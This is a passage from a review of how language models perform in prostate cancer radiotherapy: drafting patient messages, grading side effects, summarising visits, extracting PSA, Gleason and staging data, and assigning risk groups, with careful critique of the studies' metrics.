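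A later analysis of almost the same messages undermines the estimate further. Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, report that staff did better than the model on completeness, correctness and clarity, and worse only on empathy. More of the model's replies than the staff's needed major editing or were unusable. In an earlier round of grading, one clinician criticised a reply about an itchy rash for giving generic advice without asking what kind of rash it was.

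In the 2024 study, GPT-4o scored RadOnc-GPT's replies higher for correctness than the staff's (4.89 versus 4.72), whereas clinicians ranked the staff's higher. Gemini also rated RadOnc-GPT's replies above the staff's. A clinic that relied on either model to check drafts would have concluded that RadOnc-GPT's drafts were more accurate than its staff's replies.

Newer systems can write better drafts than Epic's tool. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's drafts with those of two systems that the hospital manages itself, one based on GPT-4.1 and the other on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six clinicians rated replies to 51 radiation oncology messages without knowing which system had written each reply. The average quality rating was 2.95 out of 5 for Epic, 4.27 for the GPT-4.1 system and 4.39 for the Gemini system. The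 clinicians also expected the two newer systems' drafts to need much less editing.

This shows that a poor result with one drafting tool is weak evidence about another. But Cao and colleagues selected the messages, each a single question with no earlier exchange, and did not measure how long editing took. They do not claim to have shown that the drafts were safe.

### Grading side effects

Urinary, bowel and sexual side effects can appear years after prostate radiotherapy, and the evidence for them is scattered through routine notes. Clinicians grade them on a standard scale, the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE), where grade 1 is mild, grade 2 moderate and grade 3 severe. Most clinics don't have time to read every note to assign grades.

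In *Clinical Validation of a Privacy-Preserving LLM for End-to-End CTCAE Toxicity Assessment*, Khanmohammadi, Ghanem and colleagues used a small open-source model with 8 billion parameters to assess side effects from patient records. They ran it locally so that the records stayed in the hospital. The records came from 217 men, followed for five to seven years after external beam radiotherapy. The model checked each note for ten side effects, then graded any it found. Experts had annotated 573 of the notes for comparison.

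The researchers measured accuracy with F1, a score out of 100% that combines the share of real cases the model found with the share of its findings that were real. The median F1 for finding side effects was 84%. Scores ranged from 95% for rectal bleeding to 57% for urgency, a sudden need to urinate that notes describe in much the same terms as other urinary symptoms. The median F1 for both finding and correctly flagging moderate or severe side effects was 78%. If misses and false alarms were equally common, the model would have missed about 22 of every 100 such side effects.

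When the model chose the wrong grade, it was usually off by one and usually too low. Khanmohammadi and colleagues propose using the model to send high-grade cases to a clinician. Grading too low is the more dangerous error for that purpose, although they describe the model's errors as conservative. If the model grades a man's moderate bleeding as mild, nobody reviews his case, whereas a false alarm takes a clinician a few minutes to review.

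A 2026 study by Wilson, Mastroleo and colleagues used clinical notes and men's own symptom reports from a phase 2 trial of prostate radiotherapy. CancerNetwork's *Unpacking Advances Across Radiation Oncology From ASCO GU 2026* (2026) reports that a combination of models performed strongly and that the researchers consider the approach feasible. Including men's own reports is sensible because a model that reads only clinical notes cannot find symptoms missing from them.

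Recordings of clinic visits could fill the same gap. In a pilot at the Mayo Clinic, Mastroleo, Borras-Osorio and colleagues transcribed conversations with speech-recognition software, then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify and grade the side effects that patients mentioned (*Large Language Model-Assisted CTCAE Toxicity Scoring from Clinical Conversations*, 2026).

### The Daily Dose

*The Daily Dose* (Holmes, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs at Mayo Clinic's campuses in Arizona, Florida and Minnesota. At 5 a.m. each day, it collects every participating radiation oncologist's appointment list and starts preparing an email for each doctor. During the evaluation, the program used RadOnc-GPT with GPT-4o.

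For each patient, the model retrieves the diagnosis, treatment details, radiology and pathology reports, and notes from several specialties. It arranges the main events in a timeline and then writes one short paragraph covering the diagnosis, the radiation given so far, earlier courses of radiation, current medication, recent scans, ongoing problems and the reason for the visit. For a check-up during treatment, the paragraph should also mention what the team tried last time, so the oncologist remembers to ask whether it worked. If the model finds too little information, it returns a fixed sentence to that effect.

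The prompt's instructions for prostate cancer require the summary to give the highest Gleason score on biopsy, the latest PSA, the PSA closest to diagnosis and the NCCN risk group. Asking for two PSA values is a good idea because the latest may be very low after ADT. But the value closest to diagnosis is not always the right baseline. If a man had a PSA of 8 two months before his biopsy and 14 a week after it, the closest value would be 14, which the biopsy may have raised.

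The prompt also contains its own version of the NCCN rules, and its definition of very high risk differs from the NCCN Version 2.2025 criteria given earlier. The prompt classes a man as very high risk if he has at least one of a T3b or T4 tumour, a primary Gleason pattern of 5, or more than five cores with Gleason 8 or above. The 2025 criteria require at least two of a T3 or T4 tumour, Grade Group 4 or 5, and a PSA above 40.

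| Man | The Daily Dose prompt | NCCN Version 2.2025 |
|---|---|---|
| T3b, Gleason 3 + 4, PSA 12 | Very high | High |
| T2a, Gleason 4 + 4 in 3 cores, PSA 45 | High | Very high |

The difference could affect whether an oncologist considers adding a drug such as abiraterone. The prompt also doesn't specify that the T stage must come from the rectal examination, or how to count several cores from one MRI lesion. GPT-4o may have followed the usual conventions anyway, but Holmes and colleagues did not test how often its risk groups were right. A clinic that writes guideline rules into a prompt needs someone to update them when the guideline changes.

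For new patients and consultations, the system also looks for clinical trials. It generates search terms from the patient's diagnosis and possible treatments, then searches the US trial registry for studies recruiting at the Mayo Clinic. It runs two to five searches, with a target of 7 to 15 candidate trials, and checks the patient against each trial's entry criteria. The email lists the trials he might be able to join and shows which criteria he meets and which are unknown.

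### What clinicians thought of it

A month after the launch to all of radiation oncology, Holmes and colleagues invited 110 users to complete a survey, open from 1 to 27 August 2025. Fifty-five replied, including 38 attending physicians. Of the 55, 29 used the emails daily and another 17 used them a few times a week. These 46 regular users were 84% of those who replied but only 42% of those invited, and people who had stopped reading the emails were probably less likely to reply.

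Most respondents (87%) found the system easy to use, but only 49% were satisfied with its performance, while 31% were not. Twelve people said it saved them no time, 18 said it saved less than five minutes a day, and seven said it saved more than 20 minutes.

Holmes and colleagues used the midpoint of each answer to estimate a combined saving of about 560 minutes a day. The midpoints for the groups saving up to 20 minutes add up to only 240 minutes. The remaining 320 minutes or so, more than half the estimate, would have to come from the seven people in the top group. That would be about 46 minutes each, but they had said only that they saved more than 20.

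The benefit was clearest when oncologists covered for colleagues. An oncologist who has never met a patient gains more from a short summary of his history than one who has treated him for years, but is also less likely to notice that his Gleason score is wrong. Some users reported summaries that were incorrect or left out critical information, and suggested trials that patients could not join.

One cause was that the system could not retrieve records from other hospitals. This is a particular problem in prostate cancer, where a man may have had his biopsy and years of PSA tests elsewhere. Holmes and colleagues have since built a second version that can read outside records, including PDFs, and has a redesigned trial search. They plan to offer it to every physician in the Mayo Clinic's cancer centre. They also call for formal checks of accuracy and omissions, which would be more useful than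 another satisfaction survey.

### Outlining tumours and suggesting treatment

Text can help software outline tumours for radiotherapy. *Intelligent Support for Radiotherapy* (2026), a review of language models in radiotherapy, describes Medformer, which combines scans with text features extracted by a language model. In 668 prostate cancer patients from one institution, the overlap between Medformer's tumour outlines and physicians' outlines was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.72 for the comparison method. A measure of the largest boundary errors was about 10 millimetres for Medformer and 19 for the comparison method.

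Ten millimetres is still a large error beside the bladder or rectum, so a physician has to correct the outline before anyone uses it. The review also notes that studies of this kind mostly use past data from a single centre and don't show whether better outlines reduce side effects or recurrences. Systems that suggest a treatment influence the decision more directly, but researchers have mainly tested them on past or invented cases.

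### General chatbots and search assistants

Doctors can use AI tools that their hospital hasn't installed. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US physicians from all specialties between 15 January and 2 February 2026. According to The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption*, 81% used some form of AI in their practice, up from 38% in 2023. The share using it to summarise medical research rose from 13% in 2024 to 39%. That category would include both medical search assistants and general chatbots.

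In a 2026 analysis, Hao and colleagues cite a survey by Sermo, a social network for physicians, in which 76% of clinicians had used general-purpose language models in clinical decisions. Members of an online network may be keener on such tools than other doctors. Use in clinical decisions could also mean anything from looking up a drug interaction to asking whether a patient needs ADT.

Figures for cancer specialists are weaker. In an interview with CancerNetwork (2026), the radiation oncologist Margarita Racsa cited survey data showing that more than half of oncologists use AI in some form. In a survey by two marketing companies, only 16% of oncologists said they or their colleagues were increasing their use of AI, according to EMARKETER's *Oncologists report about half of cancer patients are using AI for information*. These figures are compatible because the first measures any use and the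 second measures only increasing use.

Surveys of "AI" in radiotherapy may be about tools other than language models. Sohn (2026), in *Adoption, Perceptions, and Barriers to Artificial Intelligence in Radiation Oncology*, found that 82% of 34 respondents used AI in the clinic, but 33 of the 34 were medical physicists and the main use was automatic contouring. The fuller *ROECSG report* describes the group as a convenience sample. It also cites 2023 figures in which 93% of radiation oncology practitioners reported staff shortages, which helps explain the interest in tools that might save time.

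The most detailed data on language model use in radiation oncology are from 2024, and habits have probably changed a great deal since then. Konnerth and Altay-Langguth (2025) surveyed members of the German Society of Radiation Oncology between April and June 2024 and received complete replies from 159 of 1,213 members. About a third had never used ChatGPT, and nearly half had a free account with the older GPT-3.5 model. They used it mostly for writing (35% for administrative tasks and 30% for scientific manuscripts), and less for technical questions about radiotherapy (15%) or counselling patients (7.5%).

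*Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* found that one model's answers to real questions from radiation oncology practice were comparable to those of clinical experts in quality and potential for harm. The researchers still did not consider the model ready to be a general assistant in the clinic.

### What patients use

*Attitudes toward large language model-based Artificial Intelligence systems as an information source* (Moser, Buchecker and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of radiotherapy patients, conducted from March 2024 to February 2025. Of 438 patients invited at a Munich hospital, 400 replied. Among the patients, 18.2% had used a language model, compared with 69.5% of 200 healthcare professionals. Two thirds of the patients expected to keep trusting physicians more than language models, even as the models improved. More than half of the patients were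 women and the median age was 64, so the results may not apply to men with prostate cancer, who tend to be older.

Use has probably grown since then, but the 2026 figures are doctors' guesses. In the American Medical Association survey, 30% of physicians believed that at least half their patients used AI chatbots for medical questions, while 29% said that no patient had ever told them about doing so. In the marketing survey, oncologists estimated that about half of their patients used chatbots. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* cites a web-based study in which 21.2% of respondents had used a chatbot for health information.

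Public chatbots explain prostate cancer clearly, but *Quality and Usability of Prostate Cancer Information Generated by Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* found that several common ones gave information of moderate quality and very little practical guidance. In *Evaluation of Cancer Survivors’ Experience of Using AI-Based Conversational Tools*, lack of empathy was a major concern among breast and prostate cancer survivors, although several participants did not want empathy from a chatbot. Clinicians judged the empathy of the replies in the Mayo message study, and the patients might have scored them differently.

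Most physicians in the American Medical Association survey preferred patients to ask chatbots about medication and side effects rather than about radiology and pathology reports. Yet those reports are what a newly diagnosed man is most likely to have and least likely to understand. If he pastes in an MRI report that describes growth outside the prostate, a chatbot may tell him that he has a T3 tumour when his clinical stage is T1c. His oncologist can quickly correct this, but only if he mentions what the chatbot told him.

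## Extracting the risk inputs from reports with a language model

The quality of visit summaries, message drafts and side-effect grades depends on the facts a model finds in the record. Risk grouping requires the PSA, Gleason score, clinical T stage and biopsy core counts. Scan results matter too, since cancer in the lymph nodes or bones changes the treatment.

### Setting up the extraction

Each field needs a written definition before anyone writes a prompt. Cancer registries, which collect the same facts on every patient in a region, already have these definitions. *Prostate Abstracting 101* (Riddle, 2026), an Iowa Cancer Registry training course, defines the PSA field as the last result before the diagnostic biopsy and any treatment, no more than three months before diagnosis. If a doctor has adjusted the value for a drug that treats benign enlargement, registrars record the adjusted value,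 but they never adjust it themselves. The same rule would stop a language model from doubling a PSA that a urologist had already doubled to correct for the drug. If a report gives only "Gleason 7", registrars enter a score of 7 with unknown patterns rather than assuming 3 + 4.

Some registry rules are unsuitable for clinical use. For example, registrars round PSA to the nearest tenth, so 9.96 becomes 10.0, which can move a man with Grade Group 2 disease from favourable to unfavourable intermediate risk.

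The model also needs a way to leave a field empty, because it may invent a value if the form accepts only a number. NAACCR's *Data Standards and Data Dictionary*, a rulebook for North American cancer registries, has separate codes for an unknown number of positive cores, no needle biopsy, and nothing documented. Pathology reports often lack a PSA value. In *Large Language Model and Knowledge Graph-Driven AJCC Staging of Prostate Cancer* (2025), a Korean team found one for only 152 of 340 surgical patients in one collection and 88 of 300 in another. They tested their system only on patients with a recorded PSA, so the results don't show how often it would invent a value when the PSA is missing.

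The model should quote the passage that supports each value. The Korean team had GPT-4.1 support each value with a word-for-word quotation of at most 25 words. Fixed code can confirm that the quotation appears in the report, and a clinician can read it in seconds. Participants interviewed for *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) particularly liked being able to jump from an extracted value to its source. A genuine quotation can still come from the wrong place, such as an old biopsy result repeated in a new letter.

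The prompt should also specify the output format, usually JSON, a text layout of named fields that software can read. *Development and Validation of a Generative Artificial Intelligence-Based Pipeline* (Odisho, 2026) used GPT-4 to fill 16 fields from each of 1,800 prostate MRI reports, taking about nine seconds and costing just under one cent per report. The completion rate was 100%, but a wrong value in the right format also counts as complete. Odisho relied on earlier tests for accuracy, including one on 424 reports that found a median per-field accuracy of 98.1%.

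The last step is to test the prompt on reports that experts have read independently and that nobody used while writing it. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a protocol for a study of AI on prostate MRI, adds a check for stability. The team will run the same prompt a second time on at least 300 patients, and once more with a different model. Disagreement between runs suggests that a field is unreliable, but agreement doesn't prove that a value is right, because the same mistake can occur in each run.

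### An invented report and its fields

The pathology report for the 66-year-old in the earlier sections might read like this:

> Prostate, needle biopsy. Clinical details: raised PSA, one lesion on MRI.
>
> A. Right base, 2 cores: benign.
>
> B. Right mid, 2 cores: adenocarcinoma, Gleason 3 + 3 = 6, in 1 of 2 cores.
>
> C. Right apex, 2 cores: adenocarcinoma, Gleason 3 + 4 = 7, in 2 of 2 cores, occupying up to 40% of a core.
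>
> D. Left base, 2 cores: benign.
>
> E. Left mid, 2 cores: atypical glands in 1 core, suspicious but not diagnostic.
>
> F. Left apex, 2 cores: benign.
>
> G. MRI lesion, right apex, 3 cores: adenocarcinoma, Gleason 3 + 4 = 7, in 3 of 3 cores.

| Field | Value | Supporting passage |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Gleason score | 3 + 4 = 7 | "Gleason 3 + 4 = 7" (C and G) |
| Systematic cores | 3 positive of 12 | "in 1 of 2 cores" (B), "in 2 of 2 cores" (C), core totals in A to F |
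| Cores from MRI lesion | 3 positive of 3 | "in 3 of 3 cores" (G) |
| Uncertain cores | 1 | "suspicious but not diagnostic" (E) |
| PSA | Not stated | "raised PSA", with no number |
| Clinical T stage | Not stated | None |

The model should not supply the man's PSA of 7.1 here, because that number is in the laboratory table. It should also ignore the 40% in part C, which is how much of one core was cancer.

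Code can then convert 3 + 4 to Grade Group 2, count the lesion as one core and calculate that 4 of 13 cores are positive, or 31%. Keeping the two counts separate also lets the code apply a rule that uses only systematic cores, which gives 3 of 12, or 25%.

Real records can contain contradictions. In one of Riddle's practice cases, the procedure note describes 12 systematic cores and 4 from a lesion, while the pathology report lists 23 and 5. The cores may have broken into pieces on the way to the laboratory. Registrars give the pathology report priority, and a model that reads both documents needs the same instruction.

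### Results from Veterans Affairs hospitals

Dykstra, Tsao and colleagues (2026), in *Phenotyping Prostate Cancer in a National Health System Using Large Language Models*, tested extraction on a much wider range of records. They wrote prompts to extract 30 features from seven types of report. The reports came from more than 130 US Veterans Affairs facilities and dated from 1999 to 2025. Depending on the task, they used GPT-4o or Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters.

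| Report | Feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate biopsy | Total number of cores | 98.0% accuracy |
| Prostate biopsy | Number of positive cores | 95.0% accuracy |
| Pelvic MRI | PI-RADS score | 98.0% accuracy |
| Pelvic MRI | Lesion location and size | 100% accuracy |
| PSMA PET | Cancer in lymph nodes | 100% positive predictive value |
| PSMA PET | Cancer in bone | 97.9% positive predictive value |
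| CT | Cancer in lymph nodes or bone | 88.0% to 90.3% positive predictive value |
| Pelvic MRI | Cancer in lymph nodes or bone | 84.2% to 86.4% positive predictive value |

PI-RADS is a radiologist's rating, from 1 to 5, of how suspicious a lesion looks on MRI. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, while positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive answers that are right. At a PPV of 86%, the model would be wrong about 14 of every 100 men it lists as having metastases.

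Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the model finds. If 40 men have cancer in the lymph nodes and the model flags 20 of them and nobody else, its PPV is 100% but its recall is 50%. The PPVs in the table therefore don't show how many men with metastases the models missed.

The biopsy results are good enough to be useful, but the count of positive cores is wrong in one report in 20, which matters for men near the 50% limit. Judging by the confidence intervals, Dykstra and colleagues probably tested most biopsy and MRI features on about 100 reports each, fewer than one per facility. The models could do much worse than these averages at a hospital with an unusual report layout. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

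### Why CT and MRI reports are harder

Dykstra and colleagues attribute most of the lower PPVs on CT and MRI to ambiguous language. Radiologists judge lymph nodes on these scans largely by size and shape, and a slightly enlarged node may contain cancer or only inflammation. A report might therefore describe a "borderline node, metastasis not excluded", which is neither a clear yes nor a clear no. PSMA PET shows the cancer more directly, so radiologists can often be more definite.

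Some of the difference could also come from how common metastases are in each group, since men who have a PSMA PET scan are more likely to have them than men having a first prostate MRI. Suppose a model flags 95% of men with metastases and wrongly flags 2% of men without them. If 400 of 1,000 men have metastases, it flags 380 correctly and 12 wrongly, a PPV of 97%. If only 100 of 1,000 have them, it flags 95 correctly and 18 wrongly, and the PPV falls to 84% even though the model's error rates are the same.

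Allowing the model to answer "maybe" would represent ambiguous reports more accurately than a forced yes or no. In *Automated Extraction of Unstructured Post-SBRT Toxicity Data from Radiology Reports*, Pijanowski, Mezgueldi and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 classify progression after lung radiotherapy as yes, no or maybe. In prostate cancer, a "maybe" and its supporting passage could go to the oncologist, who can look at the scan. A study of Chinese PSMA PET reports that is recruiting patients also aims to recognise uncertainty, according to TrialX's *Large Language Model-Assisted cTNM Annotation From Chinese PSMA PET/CT Reports*.

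Models also do better at copying a value than at working one out. In *Evaluation of large language models for PI-RADS score extraction*, Wen, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to assign PI-RADS scores from free-text descriptions. Agreement between the two models was 0.52, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.68 between an expert radiologist and a less experienced one. If the radiologist gave no score, "not stated" is a safer answer than the model's own estimate.

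Errors about lymph nodes are serious because treatment often depends on whether the nodes contain cancer. *Impact of PSMA PET Staging on Initial Treatment* (Miller, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared veterans with cancer in the nodes on PSMA PET and veterans with no spread. The first group received drugs of the class that includes abiraterone and enzalutamide at about seven times the rate of the second, and were much less likely to have surgery.

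### Five newer models on German PET reports

In *Automated PROMISE V2 Scoring from PSMA PET/CT Reports Using Large Language Models*, Speicher, Demirkol and colleagues (2026) tested five models between January and March 2026 on turning German PSMA PET reports into PROMISE V2 scores, which have separate parts for the prostate area, the pelvic lymph nodes and distant metastases. They counted an answer as correct only if all three parts matched the experts' score. They tried a short prompt of about 250 words and a long one of about 2,000 words with detailed rules for interpreting phrases and resolving contradictions.

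| Model | Agreement, short prompt | Agreement, long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 86.5% |
| Grok 4 | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.5% | 80.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.2% | 74.6% |

The long prompt helped every model, and it helped DeepSeek-V3.2 the most. A clinic that tried only the short prompt would have rejected DeepSeek-V3.2, even though it outperformed GPT-5.4 with the long prompt. Speicher and colleagues don't mention using a separate set of reports to develop the long prompt, so some of the gain may be specific to the reports they tested.

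The best result, Gemini 3 Flash's 86.5% agreement, represents 109 of 126 reports. The team had excluded 52 of the original 178 reports (29%) because the findings were ambiguous or the reporting unclear. If the model had failed on all 52, its agreement would have been 61% (109 of 178), and if it had got half of them right, 76%. The real figure is unknown, and for some of these reports the best answer would have been "uncertain", which the output format did not allow. A clinic can't leave out ambiguous reports, and they are where an oncologist would most want to know that the model was unsure.

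Most errors concerned the prostate area, where all five models gave a stage that was too low more often than one that was too high. GPT-5.4's stage was too low in 21 reports and too high in three. Speicher and colleagues suggest that the models choose the lower category when the wording is not explicit. The experts had also looked at the scans, so a model could be marked wrong on a finding that was clearer in the image than in the text. These errors should not affect the risk group, which uses the stage from the rectal examination, as long as the software keeps the two stages in separate fields.

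### Checking values against staging rules

Some extraction errors contradict other values from the same report, so rule-based code can find them. The Korean team used Mistral-Small-3.2, an open model that ran on two ordinary graphics cards, to extract 16 fields from each report on a removed prostate. Code then checked the values against staging rules. For example, a pT2 tumour cannot have grown outside the prostate, a patient with positive lymph nodes cannot be N0, and a Gleason score has to match its Grade Group.

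The rules flagged 5 of 150 patients in the first collection. In one report, the pathologist had marked the Grade Group with an X in a table. The model extracted the patterns correctly as 3 and 4 but gave Grade Group 3 instead of 2. In two other reports, the model recorded no growth outside the prostate for pT3a tumours, because the pathologist had described the growth without using the usual term.

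The checks caught only a small share of the errors. The model's accuracy of 97.3% on 2,400 values means about 65 were wrong or missing. In a second collection of 88 reports, accuracy was 93.8%, with about 87 values wrong or missing, and the rules flagged none of them. If a model misreads 3 + 4 as 4 + 3 and also returns Grade Group 3, the two values agree and the rules miss the error. Consistency rules are easy to apply and worth using, but finding no conflicts is weak evidence that the values are right.

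### An agent that finds its own records

In all these studies, somebody chose the reports for the model to read, but RadOnc-GPT, the Mayo Clinic agent used for the visit summaries and message drafts, finds them itself. Given a patient's number and a task, its language model, GPT-4o, chooses from a list of approved functions that each fetch one kind of record, such as pathology reports or urology notes. It reads the results, then requests more records or writes its answer.

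Holmes and colleagues return the newest records first and, in the rare cases where the total is too long, trim text from the end, so the oldest records are cut first. In a man with prostate cancer, these could include his original biopsy or his lowest PSA after radiotherapy.

They tested the agent in two stages. In the first, it copied facts from database fields for 500 patients, and software could check the results without human review. It got all 3,000 demographic values right and reproduced the radiotherapy courses correctly for 497 patients. Early in this stage, the team found that the model sometimes cut off course names that began with a number, and they corrected the fault.

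In the second stage, which required judgement, the agent read notes and reports to decide whether 395 patients had one of three outcomes: recurrence of prostate cancer, recurrence of head and neck cancer, or bone damage in the jaw after radiotherapy. According to the reference labels, 40 of the 80 men in the prostate group had a recurrence, defined as PSA failure, a PSA rise that led to treatment, or recurrence on a scan or biopsy. The agent agreed with the labels for 74 men (92.5%). After an oncologist reviewed the six mismatches, the agent's accuracy rose to 95.0%, but it had still missed three recurrences.

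Another Mayo Clinic team gave the language model a smaller role. In *Hybrid AI framework for automated prostate cancer disease state ascertainment* (Ayub, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), fixed code applied the PSA thresholds, and GPT-4o extracted metastases and progression from the records. Among 200 patients, accuracy was 90% for biochemical recurrence and 87% for metastases. The two systems were tested on different patients and used different definitions, so these figures don't show which design is better. Fixed rules still depend on correct treatment dates, and the framework got the dates of surgery, radiotherapy and ADT right in only 92% to 94% of cases.

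### When the answer key is wrong

RadOnc-GPT disagreed with the reference labels 48 times across the three outcomes. Holmes and colleagues report that the label was wrong in 30 of these cases (63%), the agent was wrong in 13, and the evidence was insufficient in 5. Their final accuracy figures don't quite match this count, because they correspond to 18 errors by the agent, which would leave 25 wrong labels. On either count, the label was wrong in at least half of the disagreements.

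The finding applies much less to prostate cancer, because 25 of the 30 wrong labels concerned jaw damage. Of the six prostate mismatches, the agent was wrong in four and the label was wrong in two. In each of those two, the chart reviewers had missed a small lymph node recurrence.

Other evidence confirms that reference data contain many errors. *Validation of primary and outcome data quality* compared a Swedish breast cancer registry with medical records and found that the registry had captured only 47% of regional recurrences. SEER, the US national cancer registry programme, had to review and correct PSA values for cases from 2004 to 2013. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records* (2025), experts confirmed that a model had found some diagnoses human annotators had missed.

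But the way Holmes and colleagues corrected the labels could only raise the agent's score. They had one oncologist for each group of patients review only the cases where the agent and the label disagreed, and they excluded the cases nobody could settle. Nobody reviewed cases where the agent and the label were wrong in the same way. A fairer review would include a random sample of the cases where they agreed and hide from the reviewers which answer came from the model.

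Another problem is that an answer key drafted by a language model can contain answers the prompt didn't allow. The Korean team had GPT-4.1 label their second collection and then reviewed the labels by hand. For metastases, GPT-4.1 used pMx, meaning "not assessed", which was not on the prompt's list of allowed answers, and the reviewers kept it. Mistral-Small-3.2 had the same list and answered "Not mentioned", which counted as an error. This mismatch was the main reason the F1 score, which combines PPV and recall, was only 0.455 for patients whose overall stage was unknown. The overall F1 for extraction in that collection was 0.968.

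### What an average can hide

A system that fills 16 fields could average 98% accuracy and still get the clinical T stage wrong in 32 of every 100 men, if it made no mistakes in the other 15 fields. Lesion size and location are easy to extract and raise the average, but they don't affect the risk group.

Accuracy on a single field can also mislead. In the German study, 86 of the 126 men had no cancer in the pelvic nodes, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 68% of the time but missed every man with cancer there. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 92.9% accuracy on this field, but it staged the disease too low in seven of the 40 men with cancer in the nodes, or about one in six.

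A clinic therefore needs results for each field, including recall for the findings that change treatment. It should also count how many errors would change a man's risk group. For a man with Grade Group 2, a PSA of 7, a T1 tumour and 13 cores sampled, recording 6 positive cores as 7 takes him over the 50% limit and into unfavourable intermediate risk, while recording 4 as 5 leaves his risk group unchanged.

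## Turning the inputs into a risk group and a treatment recommendation

Software can turn a man's PSA, grade, stage and core counts into a treatment recommendation in three ways. A language model can answer using only what it learned in training. Developers can also give the model guideline text, either in the prompt or through retrieval. Or the model can only extract the facts, while a rule-based algorithm assigns the risk group and looks up the treatments.

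Each design tends to fail in a different way. A model working alone might apply thresholds from an old edition of a guideline. A model with the current guideline might find the right table but use the wrong row. A well-tested algorithm would avoid both mistakes, but its result could still be wrong if the model extracts the wrong facts.

### Extraction with fixed rules

In *Automated risk stratification in localized prostate cancer using an AI-assisted framework* (2025), Ayub, Naqvi and colleagues tested the combination of extraction and rules on the records of 397 men at the Mayo Clinic. GPT-4 extracted the T stage, Gleason patterns, Grade Group, core involvement and prostate volume from each man's biopsy and MRI reports. Fixed code combined these with his PSA at diagnosis and assigned him to one of the six NCCN risk groups then in use. The team developed the prompts on a small part of the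 data and tested them on separate cases.

The system assigned the same risk group as the experts for 89% of the men, compared with 79% for two novice reviewers who did the same job by hand. The result is useful to anyone who employs junior staff to read charts, but it does not show how the system compares with an oncologist.

A wrong T stage caused 21 of the 43 errors, and a wrong number of positive cores caused 13. GPT-4 got the T stage right in 90% of cases, compared with 77% for the novices. If the 90% figure covers all 397 men, GPT-4 made about 40 staging mistakes, and only about half of them changed the risk group. For example, a man with Grade Group 4 cancer is high risk whether his stage is T1 or T2.

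The source of the T stage is a bigger concern than the error rate. GPT-4 had only the biopsy and MRI reports, not the consultation notes where doctors usually record the rectal examination. Ayub and colleagues do not explain where their experts found the stage. If the experts also relied on MRI, part of the 89% agreement is on an MRI-based stage, which the guidelines exclude. If they used the examination, many of GPT-4's documents probably lacked the information it needed. Either way, giving the model the consultation notes would probably help more than improving the prompt.

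### What the clinicians' score measures

The same team presented a follow-up at a 2025 cancer conference. According to UroToday's *ASCO 2025* (2025), it included 858 men, but only 500 were used to test risk grouping. GPT-4 again extracted the facts, and fixed rules assigned the group. Two clinicians independently prepared the reference answers. The system's F1 score was 0.89, compared with 0.58 for the treating clinicians' documentation.

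F1 combines recall with precision, which is another name for positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A missing risk group lowers the F1 score, just as a wrong one does. Suppose 100 men have unfavourable intermediate-risk cancer. Their doctors' notes record that group for 41 of them and no group for the other 59, and never assign it to anyone else. Precision is 100%, recall is 41%, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.41 ÷ 1.41, or 0.58. Doctors who never misjudged a patient could therefore get the study's score of 0.58 because they left the risk group out of some notes.

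UroToday does not report how many notes lacked a risk group or how the researchers counted them, so these notes could explain most of the gap or very little of it. The men were also seen between 2004 and 2024, so a risk group that a doctor assigned correctly under the NCCN edition of the time could conflict with a newer edition. A doctor who wrote only "intermediate risk" may have had no reason to add a subgroup.

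Missing documentation is a problem because the next reader cannot use a risk group that nobody wrote down, and software that fills it in would help. But 0.58 is a poor measure of clinicians' judgement. A fair comparison would give oncologists the same reports, ask each for a risk group and score the answers. It would also need reference answers based on the rectal examination. Otherwise, a doctor who felt the prostate and correctly recorded T1c could score lower than a model that relied on the MRI.

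### Treatment options with and without guideline text

For each of the other 358 men, GPT-4 listed treatment options, and the researchers compared its list with the output of a decision tree based on NCCN guidelines.

| How GPT-4 produced the list | All correct options | Only some correct options | Lists with fabricated options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 35% | 65% | 71% |
| With retrieved guideline text | 64% | 36% | 32% |
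| From the decision tree's output | 94% | 6% | Not reported |

Retrieval nearly doubled the share of complete lists and more than halved the share with fabrications, but the lists for about 115 men still included fabricated options.

A complete list counted as fully accurate even if it contained a fabricated option, so the accuracy figure alone does not reflect fabrications. When GPT-4 worked alone, 65% of its lists were incomplete and 71% had a fabricated option, which means at least 6% were complete but still contained a fabrication.

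UroToday does not define "fabricated option". It could mean a treatment that does not exist, or a real one that the decision tree did not permit for that patient, such as long-term ADT for a low-risk man. The second is more worrying, because a busy reader has no reason to question a familiar drug name.

The 94% mostly measures how well GPT-4 copied the answers supplied by the decision tree, because the tree was also the scoring standard. GPT-4 still failed to pass on a complete list for about 21 men. A clinic that already has a correct decision tree could display its output directly and use the model only to write the explanation.

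### Starting from clean data

Some studies gave the model structured facts, which removed the risk of extraction errors. Kaiser, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The interaction of structured data using openEHR and large Language models*, gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus the European pocket guideline and structured data for each of 171 consecutive men with newly diagnosed prostate cancer at a Basel hospital. They then compared the models' recommendations with those of the tumour board, the meeting where specialists agree on a plan.

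Both models agreed with the board 93% of the time. Most of the 15 disagreements arose because the models lacked clinical information that the board had. In five of the 171 cases (3%), however, a recommendation went against the European guideline even though the model had the guideline and every relevant fact. These cases matter most for judging retrieval, because neither better records nor more guideline text would have prevented them.

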